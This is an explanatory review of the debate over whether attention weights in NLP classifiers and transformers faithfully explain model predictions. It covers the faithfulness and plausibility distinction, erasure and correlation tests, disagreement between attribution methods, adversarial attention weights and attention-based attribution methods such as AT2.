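# Attention weights as explanations in natural language processing: faithfulness, stability and methods of improvement

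## What are attention weights, and what would make them an explanation?

Attention weights are non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that set how much each position in a text contributes to a weighted sum inside a neural network. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced them to automatic translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one vector of fixed length, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new model kept one vector per source word and computed a new set of weights over those vectors for each word of the translation. Attention soon became a standard component in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

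Because each word has one weight, researchers can also print a text as a heatmap, with the heavily weighted words shaded darker, and offer it as an explanation of the model's answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate why people want such explanations with the example of a system that reads a prisoner's court documents and recommends for or against bail. Its designers would need to know if its recommendation rested on the words "white" or "black". Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights can show this.

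### The classifier behind most of the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from small text classifiers, which read a film review, a news article or a hospital discharge summary and output a label such as "positive" or "negative". Many later studies reused the design of *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019).

The model first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector learned in training that is the same wherever the word appears. An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states, one vector h_t for each position t. The usual encoder is a BiLSTM, a bidirectional long short-term memory network. Half of it reads the text from left to right and updates a state at every word, and the other half does the same from right to left. The two states at position t are joined end to end to form h_t, which therefore reflects the surrounding words as well as the word at t. Bahdanau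 and colleagues wrote that each such vector in their own two-way encoder contains information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words nearby.

Next the model gives every hidden state a score, e_t. Additive attention, the form that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, computes

e_t = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q)

Here v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters, tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and Q is a query, a vector that represents, for example, the question in a question-answering task. Scaled dot-product attention uses a simpler score, h_t·Q/√m, where m is the dimension of the vectors. A plain classifier has no question to supply Q, so the classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) replace the W₂Q term with a learned constant.

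A softmax converts the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. For the three-word text "dull little film", scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

The model then multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results to get h_α = Σ α_t h_t. This vector is the only input the output layer receives from the text. The output layer, with parameters θ, maps it to a prediction, ŷ = σ(θ·h_α), where σ turns raw numbers into probabilities. Training adjusts all of these parts together to predict the correct labels, and with ordinary attention no term in the training loss measures whether the weights would inform a human reader.

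Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, repeat the weighted sum many times. In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each position's current representation. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the dimension of the key, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the values is the output. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. Every position therefore has its own weights over the text. Each layer runs eight of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, and the encoder has six layers. For a sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), the encoder alone computes 960 sets of weights, while the BiLSTM classifier computes one. Each layer also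 adds its input back to its output, so some information bypasses the attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues still thought that attention "could yield more interpretable models", because many heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models produce words that their instructions forbid, is more cautious. It describes attention weights as a routing signal and warns against treating them as a direct indicator of what information the model used.

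### Why a heatmap looks like a reason

Heatmaps of attention weights date from the method's introduction, when Bahdanau and colleagues printed grids with the English source words along one side, the French translation along the other, and a shaded square for each weight. In one grid, the weights cross over where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", as they should, since French reverses the order of the words. They wrote that the plots let a reader see which source positions "were considered more important" for each French word. A bilingual reader can check that claim, at least roughly, by asking which English word the French one translates. This check isn't available when a classifier labels a film review "negative", because no word in the review corresponds to the label as a source word does to its translation.

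Attention weights can still look like explanations. Jain and Wallace show a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", with a heavy weight on "waste", and note that it is tempting to hold that word largely responsible for the model's classification. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reprints another of their examples, in which a model must answer "Where is Sandra?" from a text about people travelling to a garden. The largest weight falls on "garden", which makes it look as if the model found its answer there.

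Inferring a position's importance from its attention weight has some basis. The weight multiplies the vector at that position, in the only sum that reaches the output layer. The weights add up to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility, and the model learned them while learning the task. Serrano and Smith make the implied claim testable by treating the heatmap as a ranking, in which a position with more weight mattered more to the output.

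An attention weight applies to a hidden state, but a heatmap shows it on a word. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's example, the hidden state at "movie" might be only 80% "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good". Dark shading on "movie" would then mislead anyone who took it to refer to that word alone.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Much of the early confusion about attention as explanation came from researchers not saying which property they meant.

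Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is an imaginary system that explains its outputs with heatmaps. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system do better at their task, because a sensible-looking heatmap signals that the answer is correct. Yet the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two can do harm. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

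An explanation can also be faithful without being convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a weather model that forecasts rain because the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would believe that explanation, but it would be faithful if the model did work that way, and the model's designers would very much want to know about it.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, arguing that people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject correct labels as a test, since wrong predictions have causes too. Serrano and Smith likewise count a model as interpretable even when it errs, provided it faithfully shows what led to the error.

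Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. That question seems more useful for attention, although several of the 2019 studies asked for a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses the two terms, adds utility (whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal), and lists attention weights among the methods for scoring input words.

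### Stability is not insensitivity

Two further properties both concern change, and papers often run them together.

Attention is more stable the less its weights change when the model is trained with a different random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, or when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) shows word importance from attention in two runs that differ only in their seed. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reword "This film is just plain horrible" as "This movie is just plain terrible" and compare the attention heatmaps.

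A prediction is insensitive to attention if it does not change when a researcher overwrites a trained model's attention weights and holds everything else fixed. The test compares the predictions before and after this change. Because the researcher chooses the new weights, the test does not measure how much the weights would vary on their own.

*SEAT* confuses stable attention weights with predictions that are insensitive to those weights. Hu and colleagues want attention that holds steady across random seeds and small edits to the input, but their formal condition for stability is that adding any small disturbance δ to the weights should change the prediction by no more than a small amount α. They argue that seeds and edits act on the weights like added noise, so a model that tolerates noise in its weights is implicitly robust to both.

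The step does not hold in general. The output layer uses θ·h_α, which equals Σ α_t(θ·h_t). If θ·h_t is the same at every position, any weights that sum to 1 give exactly the same prediction. But the scores e_t depend on other components of h_t, and nothing in the task now constrains them, so two training runs may end with very different weights. It is also possible that every run arrives at the same weights and that changing them flips the label. Training for one property might still improve the other in practice, but that would need to be tested by experiment.

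The two properties also bear on faithfulness in different ways. If a prediction stays the same however the attention weights are changed, it is hard to argue that the model made it because of those weights. Instability is evidence against faithfulness only under a further assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg identify two such assumptions in the literature. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so an explanation method that gives them different explanations is unfaithful. The second is that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly about them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without defending them, and the first is open to doubt. Models trained with different seeds may rely on different words to reach the same label, in which case faithful heatmaps would differ too.

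Authors use terms such as "stability" differently. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) proposed "sensitivity" and "stability" as separate criteria for explanations of any kind. They found that how faithful a method appears can vary substantially with the criterion used.

### Measuring a change in prediction or in weights

Jain and Wallace measure the change in a prediction by total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions:

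TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

The TVD ranges from 0 to 1. If a classifier's prediction changes from 90% negative and 10% positive to 60% negative and 40% positive, the TVD is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. With two labels, it equals the size of the change in either label's probability.

For the distance between two sets of attention weights they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each set with the average of the two, ᾱ = (α₁ + α₂)/2:

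JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁‖ᾱ) + ½ KL(α₂‖ᾱ), where KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t/q_t)

If one model gives the words in the earlier example, "dull little film", weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a second gives them (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the average is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). The first KL term is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45), or 0.460 + 0 − 0.150, which is about 0.31. The second term is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is also about 0.31. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.693, which two sets of weights reach only when no word has a nonzero weight in both. The most heavily weighted word can therefore change from "dull" to "film" while the JSD stays below half its maximum, so a middling value in a paper can still reflect a change in the top word. Serrano and Smith apply the same formula to output distributions, so their JSD figures describe changes in predictions.

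### Measuring faithfulness by erasure

Neither distance says whether the highlighted words mattered. Erasure tests go at that directly, by removing words and watching the prediction. The most common pair of scores comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label j on input x, and let r be the rationale, the set of words that the explanation picks out. Then

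comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r alone)_j

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its words should make the model's answer much less probable. It should also have low sufficiency, because its words alone should make the answer nearly as probable as the full text does. (Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score means a more sufficient rationale.) DeYoung and colleagues illustrate the scores with a multiple-choice question to which the model answers "Forest". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "Forest" a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.90 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 (0.95 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.95 − 0.90), both good scores. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that removing the rationale made the answer more probable.

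Attention gives every word a weight, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to decide which words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues take the top k words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. To depend less on a single cut-off, they also average the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They report scores for a random ordering of the words as a comparison, because deleting half of a text will make most classifiers perform worse, whichever half is deleted.

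Serrano and Smith erase attention weights, leaving the text and hidden states unchanged. They set chosen weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1, so that the summed vector does not shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. They test whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states. This is a lower standard than correctly ranking the words, because it ignores how the encoder has already mixed information from different words.

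### How the debate began

By the start of 2019, many papers had presented attention weights as an explanation of how a model works, usually without testing the idea. That February, Jain and Wallace posted *Attention is not Explanation*. They proposed that faithful weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that very different weights should produce a different prediction. They concluded that neither condition holds consistently in BiLSTM models. Serrano and Smith's independent study followed in June.

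The reply to Jain and Wallace first appeared as a blog post. They revised their paper in response to the discussion, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) expanded the post's argument into a full paper, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the altered weights. They argued that a trained component computes the weights from the text, so replacing them separately for each input does not show that any trained model would produce the replacements. They also argued that attention could be an explanation without being the only one, and that whether it counts as one depends on what "explanation" means.

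In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) listed 28 works that had joined the debate, most often on text classification, and complained that researchers in different areas seldom cited one another.

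## Do attention weights agree with other measures of which words mattered?

Jain and Wallace expected faithful attention weights to agree with other measures of which words matter, but in their classifiers the agreement was usually weak. How much this counts against attention depends on how reliable the other measures are, and later studies found that they often disagree with each other.

### Gradients, leave-one-out and Kendall's τ

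Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM models with attention on three kinds of task. Seven tasks were two-way classification, including judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST and IMDB), telling hockey posts apart from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups), and detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. The others were question answering and natural language inference (SNLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored each word in every test text in two ways.

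The first score is a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input at one word changes slightly:

g_t = |∂ŷ/∂x_t|

Here x_t is the input entry that marks which word is at position t. Changing a word would normally change the attention weights too, since the model computes them from the text. Jain and Wallace kept the weights at their original values because they wanted to know how much a word matters given the attention the heatmap shows it receiving.

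The second score, leave-one-out, is the total variation distance between the model's predictions with and without the word. The whole model runs again after the word is deleted, so it recomputes its attention weights.

Kendall's τ then compares each set of scores with the attention weights. It takes every pair of words in the text and checks whether the two measures put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

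Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means the two measures put 70% of word pairs in the same order.

The table gives the mean τ between attention and each score for some of the tasks. Ranges cover the classes within a dataset. The averaging encoder is a simpler model that Jain and Wallace trained for contrast. It passes each word's vector through one small layer without combining it with the vectors of neighbouring words.

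| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

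The BiLSTM correlations are mostly statistically significant but weak. On IMDB, the mean correlation is only 0.37, though nearly every review has a significant correlation because a long text contains many pairs of words.

### Why the averaging encoder matters

The two models use the same attention mechanism, so the contrast suggests that the problem comes from how the encoder processes the words before attention is applied. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM causes it by mixing information from different words in its hidden states.

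The algebra bears this out. With the weights fixed, and leaving aside the final activation function, the gradient at word t is

Σ_s α_s (θ·∂h_s/∂x_t)

In the averaging encoder, h_s depends only on word s, so every term vanishes except α_t(θ·∂h_t/∂x_t). The attention weight is a factor of the gradient, which guarantees some agreement between the two. In a BiLSTM, word t can affect the output through every hidden state, including heavily weighted ones at other positions.

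The averaging encoder's high correlations are therefore partly due to how Jain and Wallace defined the gradient. Leave-one-out doesn't have this built-in link, since it recomputes the weights, and the averaging encoder's correlations were still higher than the BiLSTM's, by about 0.375 on average.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so the order of many irrelevant words can outweigh that of the few that matter. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives an example with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method scores the first six words from 0.01 to 0.06 in rising order and "great" 1.00. Another scores the first six from 0.06 to 0.01 in falling order and "great" 0.80. Both give "great" by far the highest score. But only the six pairs that include "great" are in the same order, and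 the other 15 are reversed, so τ = (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's r, which compares the sizes of the scores, is 0.99.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words add noise to τ, but replied that noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and it doesn't. On average, that correlation is more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out, with SNLI the only exception. Noise would also not explain why the averaging encoder does better.

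The reply is good but incomplete, because it assumes that the order of the unimportant words is equally noisy for every measure. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures only on the top few words. They also admitted that how high τ should be is subjective.

### The other measures disagree too

Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute these correlations. The main challenge came later and concerned what the correlations could prove. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. If such measures disagree with one another, a low correlation with attention is hard to interpret.

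Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five newer feature attribution methods, meaning methods that score each input word by its influence on a prediction:

- LIME masks random words many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those on a reference input.
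- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP adapt Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

They used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, on five datasets. They trained each model with three random seeds and explained 500 test examples per run. DistilBERT has many sets of attention weights, so they combined these across layers using attention rollout. The table gives the mean τ for some of the pairs.

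| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, IMDb | BiLSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

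On DistilBERT, only methods that share an implementation agree even moderately. Attention agrees with DeepLIFT more closely than Integrated Gradients does, so rejecting attention for low agreement would mean rejecting nearly every other method too. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation.

The BiLSTM column for IMDb is evidence against such a general conclusion. There the other methods agree well with each other but poorly with attention, as Jain and Wallace reported for that kind of model and task. But even this result is not robust. Jukić and colleagues trained BiLSTMs of the same design and found a τ of only 0.28 between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on IMDb, where Neely and colleagues found 0.73. The two studies used different word vectors and test samples, and neither isolates the cause of the difference.

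Measured agreement is somewhat higher with a better correlation measure, but still low. For the same two methods with DistilBERT on IMDB, Jukić and colleagues report 0.13 by Kendall's τ and 0.27 by Pearson's r.

### What disagreement can show

Jukić and colleagues argue that a single trained model can have only one true ranking of its inputs by importance, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that one ideal ranking exists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, supports that doubt, arguing that disagreement is informative only when the methods share choices such as the baseline input and how to perturb the text. Otherwise they compute different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to match.

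Two measures of word importance can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone would make the model answer "positive". Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one word from the full review, so each word scores near zero because the other is still there. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a word to many subsets of the text. Some of those subsets contain neither word, so both words get positive scores.

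Redundancy of this kind may be common. Jukić and colleagues found that attribution methods agreed less on texts that the model learned easily than on ambiguous ones (a mean r of 0.24 against 0.36 on SST). They suspect that easy texts contain so many cues for the right label that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which leaves the methods little to detect. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also reports disagreement outside language, in models trained on tables of criminal-justice and credit records, and suggests that it grows with the complexity of the model.

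Low agreement with other measures is therefore fairly strong evidence against attention in BiLSTM sentiment classifiers, where Jain and Wallace's two reference measures tended to agree with each other, but weak evidence in transformers. Neely and colleagues suggest instead having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but this would measure only plausibility.

### The case for methods built to score words

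In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone should use attention as an explanation. They noted that most papers in the debate implicitly aimed to find the words most relevant to a prediction, for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, their term for feature attribution methods, are designed for that purpose. They wrote that it is odd to test attention by comparing it with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves.

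Their main technical argument concerns coverage. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, after the encoder has mixed the words together. A saliency method typically follows the whole path from the word embeddings to the output. Integrated Gradients, for instance, scores word i as

(x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_i f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

where f is the model's output for the class in question, x is the text's embeddings, b is a blank baseline, and k runs from 1 to m. The average over m steps is there because a confident model may barely react to a small change in a decisive word, which makes the gradient at x itself misleadingly small.

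Attention is cheaper, but not by much. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and a single backward pass through the network.

This argument about goals is persuasive, and Bastings and Filippova don't overstate it. They allow that attention may serve other users, and that its role inside a model is worth studying. They also concede that some saliency methods give unreliable results, and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense. The argument is weaker as practical guidance, because they endorse no particular method. A developer whose saliency methods disagree still has to choose one, and can't assume that a method finds the important words just because it was designed to.

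### Direct comparisons on large language models

Recent studies have run attention and purpose-built attribution methods through the same erasure tests, and the purpose-built methods don't consistently score higher. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five datasets. They kept words at random, giving higher-scoring words a better chance of being kept, with the same expected number of words for every method. They measured how well the remaining words preserved the model's output. In one model, attention from the last layer scored 0.493 (higher is better), compared with 0.500 to 0.505 for four gradient-based methods and 0.427 for random scores. In the other, attention scored 0.461, the gradient-based methods 0.458 to 0.467, and random scores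 0.365.

The reverse test removes high-scoring words. In one of the models, attention did better on this test than all four gradient-based methods and random scores when averaged over four of the five datasets. The fifth, the question-answering dataset BoolQ, lowered attention's overall average to 0.768, below the gradient-based methods (0.864 to 0.887) and random scores (0.779).

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention, averaged over all layers and heads, with plain gradients in seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that each method ranked highest and counted how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping as many random words. When they deleted the remaining words, attention beat gradients in all seven models on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. Across four tasks, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task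 and method did worse than random words, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Gradients often favoured function words at the start of a sentence.

Which method scores best can also depend on how the test removes words. For Llama-3.2 on a version of SNLI, the words attention selected beat random words 86.4% of the time when the unselected words were deleted, and those selected by gradients did so 83.7% of the time. When Basu and Chakraborty instead replaced the unselected words with words from other texts, attention fell to 42.6% while gradients stayed at 83.4%. On BERT, an older transformer, they also tried LIME and Integrated Gradients, which preserved the prediction best on SST-2 and worst on IMDB. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, likewise found that different types of explanation had different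 strengths.

The best reply to Bastings and Filippova accepts their goal and uses attention to reach it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, agree that averaging attention over heads is unreliable. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a source s, which may be a word or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σ_{ℓ,h} θ_{ℓh} A_{ℓh}(s)

where A_{ℓh}(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to s while the model writes its answer, and θ_{ℓh} is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random halves of the sources and recorded how probable the original answer remained. They fitted θ so that the scores predicted these changes. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 such removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text then requires no removals at all.

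AT2 predicted the effects of removal better than averaged attention or a simple gradient score did. It did about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new text, and it ran more than eight times faster than one backward pass. Attention can therefore help a developer who wants faithful scores. This doesn't make the ordinary heatmap reliable, because AT2's coefficients come from erasure experiments, and without them a reader cannot tell which heads to trust. Other recent methods also use attention as one part of a calculation. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight before computing Shapley values, on the grounds that attention weights do not directly determine a transformer's output.

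## Does the prediction change when the attention weights are changed?

Jain and Wallace also expected that if attention weights were faithful, replacing them with very different ones would change the prediction. In most of their BiLSTM classifiers, the prediction hardly changed. Later studies found large changes in models that take two texts as input instead of one, and critics questioned what overwriting weights that the model itself computes can show.

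### Shuffling the weights

The simplest test keeps a text's hidden states fixed and randomly shuffles its attention weights across positions. A weight of 0.8 on "waste" might move to "the". Jain and Wallace did this 100 times for each text, measured the total variation distance (TVD) between each new prediction and the original, and recorded the median.

For the film review containing "what a waste of time", the model's output was 0.01, a near-certain "negative", and shuffling the attention weights changed it by a median of 0.006. The prediction barely changed in many texts with one dominant weight, although these should be the most affected because a shuffle nearly always moves that weight to another word.

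The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model had predicted that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these hospital summaries are very reliable signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability falls sharply when those words lose their weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to another exception in the same results, question answering on CNN news articles, where random shuffles also often changed the output.

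### Searching for the most different weights

Jain and Wallace then looked for the worst case. For each text they searched for k alternative sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that lie as far as possible from the original weights α̂ and from one another. The search maximises

Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + (1/(k(k−1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest change in the prediction that counts as no change. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes to many possible answers add up. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a penalty of 500 times any excess over ε, averaged over the k sets, and optimised by gradient descent. They called the resulting sets adversarial attention weights and reported the largest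 JSD among those that stayed within ε.

For many texts the divergence came close to its ceiling of 0.69, so the new weights hardly overlapped with the original ones. In the film review, the weight moved from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Texts with a dominant weight were only slightly harder to manipulate. Diabetes was again the exception, but only for positive predictions, where the search found no very different weights, while for negative predictions it found them easily. This makes sense, since a summary that never mentions diabetes contains nothing in particular for the model to attend to.

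The search often succeeds because, with two labels, the prediction depends on the attention weights only through one number, the weighted average of the output scores s_t = θ·h_t. In an invented example, the hidden states for "dull little film" have output scores of −4, −3 and −5, where lower scores mean more negative sentiment. The original weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of −4, or a 1.8% probability of "positive". Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same average and so the same prediction, although "dull" now has no weight and the JSD is 0.42. An average IMDB review has 179 words, according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, so the search can adjust 179 weights while keeping only this average fixed.

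The fixed tolerance also makes the test easier to pass when the model is confident. If the original output is 0.01, an ε of 0.01 allows outputs from 0 to 0.02, so the average score can be anything below about −3.9. If the original output is 0.5, the average score has to stay between −0.04 and 0.04. A high JSD can therefore result from the model's confidence and not only from uninformative weights.

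### Are the altered weights a rival explanation?

Jain and Wallace suggested treating the adversarial weights as equally plausible explanations of the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights cannot be chosen independently of the rest of the model. They argued that the component that computes the weights is trained together with the encoder and the output layer, and that there may be no trained model that would produce weights chosen separately for each text. Jain and Wallace had already conceded part of this, writing that the attention component might score the adversarial weights as unlikely.

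The objection defeats the claim that the two heatmaps are equally good explanations, because a heatmap that no model produces does not explain any model's behaviour. It is weaker against the narrower claim that, given the same hidden states, the trained output layer would have returned the same answer for very different weights. This fact about the model counts against saying that the review came out negative because "waste" had the most weight. The complaint that the weights were chosen too freely also applies less to the shuffling test, since nobody picked the shuffles to preserve the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter later addressed their own objection by training whole models to produce different weights.

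Jain and Wallace had argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation need not be exclusive, so finding a second one does not make the first false. In the "dull little film" example, two different weighted sums come to −4, but the model computed only one of them.

This supports treating attention weights as a record of what the model computed. People who look at a heatmap usually want it to show also that the model answered "negative" because of "dull" and might have answered differently if "dull" had counted for less. The example shows that this explanation can be false even when the record is accurate. Exclusivity is a poor requirement when a text contains several sufficient cues, such as "superb" and "wonderful", because a heatmap that highlights either word is partly right. Jain and Wallace thought a model should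 highlight all the cues in such cases, but accepted that others might settle for a sufficient explanation. Neither position justifies highlighting "was", which is not a cue unless its hidden state has absorbed the meaning of nearby words, and in that case the heatmap highlights the wrong word.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that exclusivity is a reasonable demand if "explanation" means understanding how the whole model gets from inputs to outputs. They write that, by this definition, we can't understand a model through its attention if it can produce many different sets of weights for the same prediction.

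### Removing weights until the label changes

Serrano and Smith used their erasure test, which deletes attention weights and rescales the rest, instead of inventing new patterns of attention. They then checked whether the predicted label changed. They trained 24 classifiers, one for each combination of six designs and four datasets. The datasets contain questions sorted by topic (Yahoo Answers) and reviews sorted by rating (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp). Three of the designs have one attention layer over all the words. The other three are hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines words into sentences and another that combines sentences into a document. The tests alter only the last layer. In each group of three, the encoder is recurrent, convolutional (mixing each word only with its near neighbours) or absent.

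The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed when Serrano and Smith removed a single sentence's weight in the hierarchical models.

| Dataset | Highest weight, recurrent encoder | Random other weight, recurrent encoder | Highest weight, no encoder | Random other weight, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 1.8 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| IMDB | 14.4 | 3.6 | 41.4 | 9.9 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 5.4 | 39.6 | 19.8 |
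| Yelp | 10.4 | 3.4 | 26.4 | 13.6 |

With a recurrent encoder, removing the highest attention weight changed the label two to five times as often as removing a random one, but the label stayed the same in 86% to 91% of texts. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because documents are repetitive, so any of several sentences might identify a question as being about sports. They still found the result surprising because these models typically assign weights to ten sentences or fewer.

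Removing position i and rescaling the other weights changes the weighted sum by

(α_i/(1 − α_i)) · (h_α − h_i)

The effect therefore depends on both the weight and how far the hidden state h_i differs from the weighted average h_α. A weight of 0.8 multiplies that difference by 4, but if the difference is close to zero, the prediction will not change. This fits another of their findings, that removing the highest weight often changed the output distribution by almost the same amount as removing a random one, even when the highest weight was larger by 0.4.

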